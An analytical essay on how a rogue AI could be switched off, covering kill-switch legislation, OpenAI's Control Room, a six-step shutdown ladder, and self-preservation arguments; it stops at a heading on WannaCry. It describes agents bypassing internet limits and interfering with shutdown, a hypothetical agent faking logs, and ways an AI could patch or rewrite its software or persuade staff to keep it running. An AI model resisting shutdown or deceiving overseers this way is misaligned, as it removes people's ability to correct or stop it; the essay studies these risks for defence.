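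### What the US chip-security bills would require

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. The original Senate bill called for officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy took this to include a kill switch.

A later version of the bill, which a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026, required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, states that nothing in it directs the government to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Its requirements also don't apply to chips inside the United States.

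A bill in the US Congress would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has yet to pass this package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. A few days before the senator agreed, Nvidia announced that some of its cloud customers outside the United States must install software that can track where their chips are.

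Knowing where the chips are could help people find the machines an AI is running on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This narrows down the chip's location, but somebody would still have to go there and turn the machine off.

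### Keeping an AI vulnerable as a deterrent

In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose that every computing device in the world should contain a receiver for a signal that removes a superintelligent AI from the device. They want the AI to know about this off switch. They argue that cutting the power wouldn't be enough because the AI could start again from its files when the power came back, so the receivers would have to make those files inaccessible and keep the AI from returning.

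The protective functions would sit on separate hardware between a device's storage and its main processor. All data would have to pass through this hardware, so software on the main processor couldn't bypass it. If the AI killed or bribed the people in charge of the shutdown signal, automatic switches would send it anyway.

The threat is supposed to deter the AI, so that nobody ever has to send the signal. To encourage obedience further, governments would run "shelters" where law-abiding AIs could keep backup copies and survive a general shutdown.

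An off switch can deter an AI even if it is unreliable. Suppose an AI would gain 10 units of whatever it wants by seizing a data centre, and lose 100 if people shut it down for doing so. Seizing the data centre is worthwhile for the AI only if the chance of a shutdown is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A switch that worked one time in five would still deter this AI, though it would be a poor safeguard in an emergency. Even accidental flaws might help deter an AI that couldn't be sure it had found them all.

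The same threat gives the AI a strong reason to tamper with the switch first. If it could reduce the chance of a shutdown to 1%, its expected gain from seizing the data centre would be 8.9 units (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100). Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that a superintelligence could modify any existing software and steal any key that ordinary software handles, so the switch depends on the new hardware being secure. They admit that an AI that helped design the processors could leave backdoors in them, and recommend open designs that many experts can check.

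The threat also works only on an AI that cares about its own survival. An AI that cares only about its goals might accept shutdown if it expected a successor to keep pursuing them.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy acknowledge that older devices would have no receivers. They propose letting governments destroy these devices in an emergency, and want every country to make the receivers compulsory. Until then, an AI could avoid the signal by moving to a computer that can't receive it.

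## Who can switch off a running AI system today, without hacking it?

No computer has such a receiver today. People normally stop an AI system by using their authority over the machines that run it. For example, an administrator can log in and end the program. But this authority belongs to whoever controls the machines, who may not be the developer. A company may be able to stop a model on its own servers in under a minute but have no way to stop a copy on a customer's servers.

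### On the developer's own servers

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt any job in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test, the job gets an ID number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
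3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. Once someone has ordered a halt, this check fails, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

OpenAI put the control in the engines because there are only a few and they are similar, while researchers write the code for their jobs in many different ways and keep changing it. The halt doesn't depend on the job's code. That code may keep running afterward, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains, but it gets no more output from the model. For example, an agent's last command might still finish, but the agent couldn't issue another.

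A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the engines handle a huge number of requests and briefly store recent permissions. An engine that checked just before the halt order can continue until its stored permission expires. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request, so an AI that crashed it would stop itself along with everyone else's research. To escape a halt, the AI would have to make Control Room keep approving its job, or run on an engine that never checks with Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside the system.

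The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI published in August, the company's monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. Staff then have the 30 minutes mentioned earlier to establish that the alarm is false. If both steps take their full time, the halt comes about an hour after the first sign. It can now come sooner because the monitor, itself an AI model, can send the order directly to Control Room.

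In September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The monitor detected this, and a staff member acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether it was supposed to. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had full authority over the run and didn't need to hack anything, but the failed mechanism and confusion about what should happen delayed the shutdown.

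Control Room is meant to fix the mechanism. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has halted a job or how many of those halts were false alarms, so it is hard to tell how well it works.

OpenAI also paused much larger parts of its work twice in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. After the September incident, it paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that this pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

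A developer can stop its most advanced models when they are on its own machines and it is willing to accept the consequences. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow down its releases. Its monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote at the end of November that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

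Both of OpenAI's pauses mainly affected research. OpenAI has separate systems for taking models that customers use out of service. These may be just as fast, but deciding to use them is harder because other companies have built the models into their daily work. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt this work overnight.

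All these controls are software. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, pointed out in September 2025 that software safety measures assume someone can pull the plug on the hardware. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that he wanted to build kill switches into the hardware to make sure people can, because "the models are really devious".

### In a customer's closed network

Some customers run a model on a network that the developer can't reach. In 2026 this became the subject of a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which used Anthropic's model Claude in classified settings.

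Anthropic's usage rules forbid customers from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon objected to these rules and designated the company a supply chain risk, claiming, among other things, that Anthropic could disable Claude while the military was relying on it. According to Axios, Anthropic replied in an April filing to a federal appeals court in Washington that once the Pentagon has deployed the model, the company can't see what it is doing and has no kill switch or other technical means of controlling it.

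That court had already refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, but a judge in California granted Anthropic's request in a parallel case. So in April, Anthropic couldn't take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other government agencies.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it could switch Claude off, but the denial is plausible because a developer can't send a stop command to a computer network it can't connect to. A backdoor hidden in the model's weights would be an exception, since it could make Claude stop when it read a particular trigger. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that testing alone can't rule out a well-made backdoor. Someone would still have to get the trigger into the network, perhaps in a document that Claude would read.

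The members of Congress behind the kill-switch bills fear that nobody will be able to stop a dangerous AI, whereas the Pentagon feared that a private company could stop a useful one. Giving the developer an off switch would ease the concern in Congress, but it would also let the developer shut down an AI the Pentagon finds useful.

Without such a switch, the customer has to stop the system. The Pentagon's administrators can presumably end a program on their own machines. But they may know less than Anthropic about how Claude goes wrong, and Anthropic can't warn them about behaviour it can't see.

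### A model licensed to another company

A developer can also license a model's weights to another company, which adapts the model and runs it on rented machines. The developer then has a contract with that company but may have no technical control over what the company builds.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a rogue AI agent in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent in a data centre where many companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts for itself under the firm's name, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. Then it starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees from its victims.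 Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it doesn't let the developer shut down the agent. The developer could sue or end the contract, but neither would stop a program that is already running. If the firm realised what was happening, it could switch the agent off. Otherwise the data centre's operator could do it, but the operator sees only a paying tenant and may want a court order first.

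Several people could therefore stop this agent without hacking anything. The person who understands the model best has no access to it, and the people with access either don't know about the problem or have reasons to hesitate.

### An open-weight model that people have already downloaded

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Phillips quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, telling users to run it on their own hardware or on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service. Amazon can stop a copy that runs on Bedrock but has no authority to stop one on someone else's server.

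If each parameter takes one byte, the model is about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it takes a powerful server, but far less hardware than training it did. Colgan and colleagues note that the places that could run an AI system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it.

Amazon could withdraw Ergo by removing the download and asking everyone to delete their copies. If 10,000 people had downloaded it and 99% complied, a hundred copies would be left, and any of their owners could put the file back online.

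A legal recall has the same limit. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 August according to Alex Goryachev (2026), lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This can stop companies in Europe from offering the model, but it can't delete copies from the drives of people who ignore the recall or can't be identified.

Whoever controls the machine running an agent built on an open-weight model can switch that agent off. If one company's agent misbehaves, it may be enough to stop that agent and leave everyone else's copies of the model running. The lack of a central switch matters if the model itself is dangerous, or if the person who controls the machine is using the agent to do harm.

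In an interview quoted in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, Helen Toner said she expects emergency shutdowns at different layers to help with some problems. But some AI systems run on computers outside US jurisdiction, so she thinks kill switches can solve the problem "maybe to some extent, but not completely".

### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

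If the person with the most direct control can't or won't act, others can try. Colgan and colleagues order the options so that each is less precise and more costly than the one before. People would normally try them in that order.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
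| 2. Disconnect the AI from the network and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force other companies to cut the data centre off from the network | The companies that carry its traffic | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is enough for the AI, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
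| 6. Cut off its electricity from the grid | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the data centre running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Control Room belongs to the third step. Some of the failures in the table have begun to appear. Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests can get around monitoring, and agents have obtained and used passwords and accounts that their operators didn't know about.

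Most people mean the last step when they suggest pulling the plug. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow to stop an AI this way, neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly. They would first have to find where the AI was running, then determine who had the authority to order the cut.

Even then, the cut might not stop the AI. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power, as they were designed to, because customers pay for them to survive a power failure. Someone would also have to turn off the backup supply, which normally means getting the operator's help or entering the building. Anyone who can do that could switch off the servers instead, which is the fourth step. Cutting off grid power therefore adds little, and Colgan and colleagues call it a weak backstop at best. They consider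 a court order the realistic way to get a shutdown if the companies involved won't act voluntarily.

Colgan and colleagues' finding applies to a moderately dangerous AI on machines that people can identify. They expect that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, but backup power would still be an obstacle. They exclude any agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, because cutting the power is unlikely to stop it.

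### Why several steps could fail together

Colgan and colleagues think that when an AI is working against the people trying to stop it, it is wrong to assume that a ladder with six steps is safe just because it seems unlikely that every step would fail.

They list four things that can go wrong before anyone considers cutting the power. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the AI is operating independently. The AI may be using the developer's own passwords and monitoring against the developer. Or people may fail to agree in time that they have lost control.

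A capable AI could cause each of these by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people in charge, or by taking over the computers that would carry out the order. If all four happened at once, it would therefore be "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange" rather than bad luck.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the first five steps fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. But suppose that the AI manages to show everyone false logs in one emergency out of twenty, and nobody realises anything is wrong. Nobody then orders the later steps, so all five fail at least 5% of the time, 5,000 times as often. Faster off switches wouldn't help in those cases, because nobody would use them. A second source of information that the AI can't alter, such as reports from the organisations it has attacked, would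 help more.

Colgan and colleagues don't estimate how likely an AI is to manage this. Their imagined agent deceives one mid-sized firm, which seems much easier than deceiving a developer that watches its models with several independent systems. OpenAI's monitor detected the agent in September.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would require AI companies to have an off switch. The companies' main commitment to the federal government is an accord that leading AI executives signed with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary and deals largely with measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

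The most detailed proposal is Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would cover AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. According to Anadolu, a company would have to comply only if it runs such a system, offers it to outside users over a network, and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The act would require the Department of Homeland Security to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

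Companies would also have to be able to block suspicious accounts and disable individual abilities of a model. The department could require them to move services that depend on the AI to a backup system or an older version. This partly answers Barlet's objection, because a hospital that used the model could switch to the older version if that version was safe and good enough.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after any of several kinds of incident. These include an AI that:

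- sabotages an instruction to shut down
- hides its abilities or actions from monitoring
- pursues a goal that its developer never intended
- gains access to its own weights without permission
- unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage

The order would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might first tell a company to limit access to the model or reduce its computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government direct access to its servers. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in force during the secretary's review.

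A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum fine would be roughly fifteen times that. The fine should overcome a commercial reluctance to act, but it wouldn't help if the company had lost control of its model.

The bill mainly covers models on the developer's own servers, which are already the easiest to shut down. The mid-sized firm in the white paper's example would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The bill also would not cover a developer that gave away its model's weights and earned little from running the model itself. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having a control over copies on customers' closed networks. If the bill did apply to those copies, Anthropic would have to build that control.

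The bill also might not have covered the incident that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and one of their models was unreleased. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the government is to order a shutdown while the harm is still happening.

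There is still a good case for a law that covers only the largest developers. OpenAI's trouble in September shows that a company with complete authority over its machines may still fail to stop a model promptly. A legal duty would give every large developer a reason to build and maintain a reliable way to do it. The government could also order a shutdown when a company was unwilling to act, and such unwillingness is one of the four failures the white paper lists. Darren Guccione, who runs the company Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself, but would set a minimum standard for emergencies. The bill's supporters include the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which both campaign on the dangers of AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

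Colgan and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

### Who should hold the switch?

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, agrees that advanced AI needs an off switch but doesn't want the government to control it. His AI Emergency Button Act would require one in every advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave its use to the companies.

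On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He thought the requirement was so broad that it might cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. Neither chamber has voted on either bill.

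Paul is right that a broad requirement could burden harmless products, but a threshold like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act would largely solve this. Leaving the switch to the companies is a bigger weakness. It keeps officials from shutting down a product for political reasons but gives no remedy if a company refuses to stop a dangerous but profitable system.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because the bill covers development, it could apply to a dangerous model before its release, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not.

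Technology executives disagree about how much a kill switch would achieve. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports kill switches under human control. Bill Gates told Politico that having one is "not enough" and that the industry should concentrate on continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). These views are compatible, because monitoring and a switch depend on each other. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor caught the agent, but the agent kept running because the means of stopping it failed. A working switch would have been useless if no monitor had noticed the agent.

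California may act before Congress does. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to study how a kill switch for advanced AI could work, nearly two years after vetoing a bill that would have required one, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. After that he will be in the leadership of the new Democratic House majority, which should help the bill if he has to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support for mandatory kill switches in both parties. But it considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress while Trump,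 who dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, remains president.

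## How could a capable AI make itself harder to disable?

AI models now find and repair flaws in other people's software, and a capable one could do the same for the software it runs on. It could prepare its defenses before anyone attacked, whereas most plans for stopping an AI treat it as a passive target. In the strongest version of this counterargument, the AI knows its weak points better than its creators do, repairs the ones they might use to stop it, and gives nobody a reason to worry until it has finished. It would need a motive as well as the means.

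### Why would an AI avoid being shut down?

An AI could have a reason to protect itself even if it had no wish to live. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to develop certain "drives", including one to protect themselves. His usual example is a robot with the goal of playing good chess, which has a reason to stay on because it can't play while it's turned off.

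Suppose the robot would win 10,000 more games if it kept running, but there is a 50% chance that someone will unplug it today, so it can expect 5,000 wins. If giving up 100 of the 10,000 games to barricade the socket cuts the risk to 10%, it can expect 8,910 wins (0.9 × 9,900). Barricading the socket is therefore the better choice, even though survival isn't part of the robot's goal.

The robot would have the same reason to guard against hackers. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects such systems to store their data in several places, secure their computers against intruders, and learn to detect deception. These defenses would make both accidental flaws and traps less useful to their creators.

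Turner and colleagues proved a more general result, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down for good. Most possible goals favour one of the rooms, because the rooms may lead to other places and shutdown does not. If the agent could end up in any of ten states, one of them shutdown, and its goal is equally likely to favour each, it has a one in ten chance of choosing shutdown. The paper adds that avoiding shutdown is not yet a catastrophe, but would become one if the AI decided it had to disempower humanity to stay on.

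However, developers don't choose goals at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that these could outweigh its reasons to keep running. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing would do harm. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat the things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to.

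The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would give an AI only a bias towards making itself harder to disable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that shutting down any AI early makes it less likely to achieve a goal that takes time. The paper concedes that this gives the AI an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict what it will do.

Thorstad's objections seem strong for a typical well-trained model. They are less reassuring about an AI that is already doing serious harm, because its training has probably failed to make it respect people's wishes, or someone has told it to do the harm. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, though Thorstad notes that clearer instructions stopped this in three leading models.

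Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Cullen and colleagues tried to counteract them in simple grid worlds, where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. They trained the agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. The agents then chose between the two more or less at random, and collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up useful work whenever more time would let it do more good.

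*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses an AI whose top objective is to shut itself down. People would put up barriers to stop it, and it would work on a useful second objective in the meantime. If it got past the barriers, it would turn itself off. But it might neglect its work to look for a way to shut down, or put off the shutdown until it had completed the second objective as well as possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that training could also go wrong, because an AI rewarded for taking steps towards shutdown might come to value the steps themselves and stay on to keep taking them.

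### What makes a system hard to unplug

A system can be hard to stop even if it isn't trying to be. Sourbut's *Un-unpluggability* describes six features that make systems hard to unplug, and mostly leaves motives aside.

The first is rapidity. An AI might gain power too quickly for anyone to switch it off, just as nobody can switch off an explosive charge that has begun to detonate. Sourbut thinks faster off switches would help only slightly in that case, and that developers would have to anticipate the danger.

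Imperceptibility means that people don't notice the danger in time. A faulty boiler, for example, can fill a house with carbon monoxide without anyone noticing, because the gas has no smell. An AI could conceal harmful aims by behaving well whenever people might be watching. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to do this until it was too late to respond. It also claims that AI companies have explained away the warning signs they have already seen.

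Engineers deliberately make systems robust. A large website may run from data centres in several cities so that it stays up if one loses power. Engineers consider it a serious fault if one failed part can stop the whole system. Customers want AI services to be reliable too, so developers have a good reason to make them hard to stop.

When people depend on a system, shutting it down harms those who have done nothing wrong. A phone company could turn off its whole network to stop a gang from coordinating, but then its other customers couldn't call an ambulance.

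Defence covers anything that reacts to an attempted shutdown or deters people from trying. Many burglar alarms have a battery and go off if someone cuts their wires. An AI might threaten a cyberattack or rely on people who would speak up for it.

Computer viruses are so hard to get rid of because they spread, and machines that are still infected can reinfect one that has been cleaned. An AI could likewise copy itself to many machines.

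Sourbut points out in a reply to a reader that dependence, imperceptibility and robustness can all result from what people do, even if the AI doesn't aim for them. He expects dependence to cause trouble first.

### When people would rather leave it on

Companies are reluctant to turn off a product that earns them money. Sourbut expects emotional attachment to matter too, because people who think of an AI as a friend or partner may oppose shutting it down. Some may also worry about the AI's welfare. He thinks this concern is probably misplaced for current and near-future systems, but adds that nobody knows.

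An AI that wanted to stay on could take advantage of this reluctance without being extraordinarily persuasive. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $1 million, and its staff think there is a 20% chance that the AI is about to do $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million, so they should shut it down. If the AI persuades them that the chance is only 5%, the expected damage falls to $500,000, and they leave it on.

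A company can protect itself by deciding beforehand when it will stop the AI. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this by requiring staff who are still unsure to pause the agent. But an AI that could convince them the alarm was false would keep running. A tested backup system also helps, because it gives people less reason to accept the AI's excuses.

### Could an AI repair its own software?

To remove the flaws its creators might use to disable it, an AI would have to find them, then write and install repairs. Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had told open-source maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. The serious flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found took two weeks to fix on average.

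Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to report each one to a volunteer and wait. An AI with permission to change its own software would similarly not have to wait for someone else to fix its flaws. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent designed to repair flaws automatically.

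AI-written repairs are often wrong, though. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test from early 2026 in which a group at Georgia Tech gave ten combinations of agent and model 63 flaws to fix. The best combinations repaired about 71% correctly, compared with 52% for an agent tested on the same flaws in 2025. But even for the best, about 20% of the repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some agents, for example, enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overran it.

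Researchers at Northwestern University found a larger gap when they tested models on 112 real bugs. The newest model they tried stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the tests written by the program's maintainers only 61% of the time, according to Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). The researchers' paper, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), argues that a repair that only hides the symptom is worse than none, because people stop looking for the flaw.

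Models were worse at fixing harder flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated flaws that had only recently become public. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, the models fully fixed the flaw in 26% of attempts, or 65% with good guidance, and introduced a new security problem in 2.3%.

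These studies may underestimate how well an AI could protect itself. They count a repair as wrong if it breaks something the program is supposed to do, but an AI that only needed to keep running could delete any feature it didn't use. For one of the Georgia Tech flaws, the correct repair was to turn a feature off, but many agents kept part of it.

An AI could also replace code that other people wrote with its own version. The AI's creators may already know about flaws in widely used software, but that knowledge would be much less useful against the AI's replacement. Early in 2026, one engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, within days for $1,100, according to LeadDev's *How Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js in a weekend* (2026).

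Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote a C compiler that can build the Linux kernel, as InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reports. An AI could write its own compiler in the same way to try to avoid a backdoor like Thompson's. But the agents wrote theirs in Rust, so anyone who uses it still has to trust the Rust compiler.

An AI could also keep changing its own code, since an exploit often depends on details of one version of a program. Suppose the AI's creators need a week to develop an exploit, and each day there is a 20% chance that the AI rewrites the part they are studying. The chance that this part is still the same after a week is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

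AI also speeds up the attackers' work. In November 2026 Google described a system that works out flaws from published repairs, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, and then attacks websites that haven't installed those repairs. It does this without human direction, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. An AI's creators could use the same method against it if it had repaired only some of its copies. But they would need both versions of the code, and an AI has no reason to publish its repairs.

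The three methods need different resources:

| Method | Write access | Computing power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws | To the flawed software on every machine the AI uses | Often modest; the search that found the 1998 OpenBSD flaw cost about $20,000 | Probably days or weeks for a large system |
| Replacing borrowed code | The same, and somewhere to test the new version | $1,100 for the web framework, but probably far more for an operating system | Days for the framework |
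| Constant change | The same, without interruption | A steady supply | Each change has to come before the attacker finishes |

Write access is the resource that developers can most easily withhold, because a model can work on a company's servers without permission to change the software that runs it. But a developer that lets the model write and install updates to that software has given it this access, perhaps only to save its engineers time.

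None of these methods repairs the model itself. An AI with weaknesses or a planted trigger in its weights would have to retrain the weights or work around the problem. Retraining might not be enough, since Tseng and colleagues found new ways to beat every Go program they had tried to repair.

### When would these defences fail?

An AI that had repaired all its software would still need chips, electricity and a network, which other people own. The most dependable way to stop the AI is for the owner to switch off the machines, as long as people know where it is running and the owner is willing to act. The owner may refuse if the AI is profitable or explains its behaviour convincingly. The supplement also suggests that an AI could take refuge in a rogue state's data centre.

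The AI's own changes could introduce flaws. Within days of Cloudflare announcing its new framework, the security team at Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven vulnerabilities in it, two of them critical. PentesterLab (2026) reports that an automated scan by the security company Hacktron confirmed 24 problems, including one that could send a user's private data to everyone else. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) explains that the AI had worked mainly from tests of what the framework should do. Such tests rarely cover security flaws, and fixes that developers had made to the old code over the years didn't automatically carry over.

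Even so, repairs could remove most of an AI's flaws. Suppose its software has 200 flaws, the AI finds 95% of them, and 80% of its repairs work. That leaves 48. If 2% of its 190 repairs add a new flaw, the total is about 52. A second round at the same rates would reduce this to about 13, although the remaining flaws would probably be harder to find. New flaws are most likely to help the AI's creators if it is making large changes in a hurry and the creators can get the new code. An AI with more time could test each change on a copy first, or prove that the most important parts are correct.

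An AI also can't be sure that a rewritten successor would share its goals. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that a small accidental change to an AI's goals could make it act against its current goals for the rest of its existence, so it would think carefully before modifying itself. He expects an AI with many copies to want to preserve itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. This might discourage an AI from retraining its weights or building a new model, but it wouldn't discourage the AI from fixing a bug in a server program, which doesn't change the weights.

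The threat of shutdown could make an AI more willing to take this risk. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that a successor would share its goals, and a 90% chance that people will shut it down if it stays as it is. If it cares only about whether something with its goals survives, it should build the successor. It might hesitate if it thought a successor with different goals would work against it.

People could also use equally capable AI to find a way to stop a rogue AI. They would often have more computers than it does, and perhaps a copy of its weights to practise on. They would need only one flaw that stops every copy. But if AI comes to favour defenders, as Mozilla and Buterin expect, it will favour the rogue AI, which is the defender here.

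Using AI in this way wouldn't work if the rogue AI were far more capable than any model people could use against it. It could also fail if the helpers were copies of the same model, because they might share the rogue AI's goals and deliberately do the job badly. A developer could keep a separately trained model in reserve, but that model would have to be capable enough to find flaws that the rogue AI had missed.

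## Could an AI that had copied itself to many machines still be stopped?

If a rogue AI copied itself to machines around the world, its creators would have to stop every copy, including any they didn't know about. Security teams have faced a simpler version of this problem for decades, with malicious software that spreads over the internet. They have sometimes disabled it by exploiting its flaws. According to the argument that every complex system is hackable, an AI's creators could do the same.

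### The web address that stopped WannaCry

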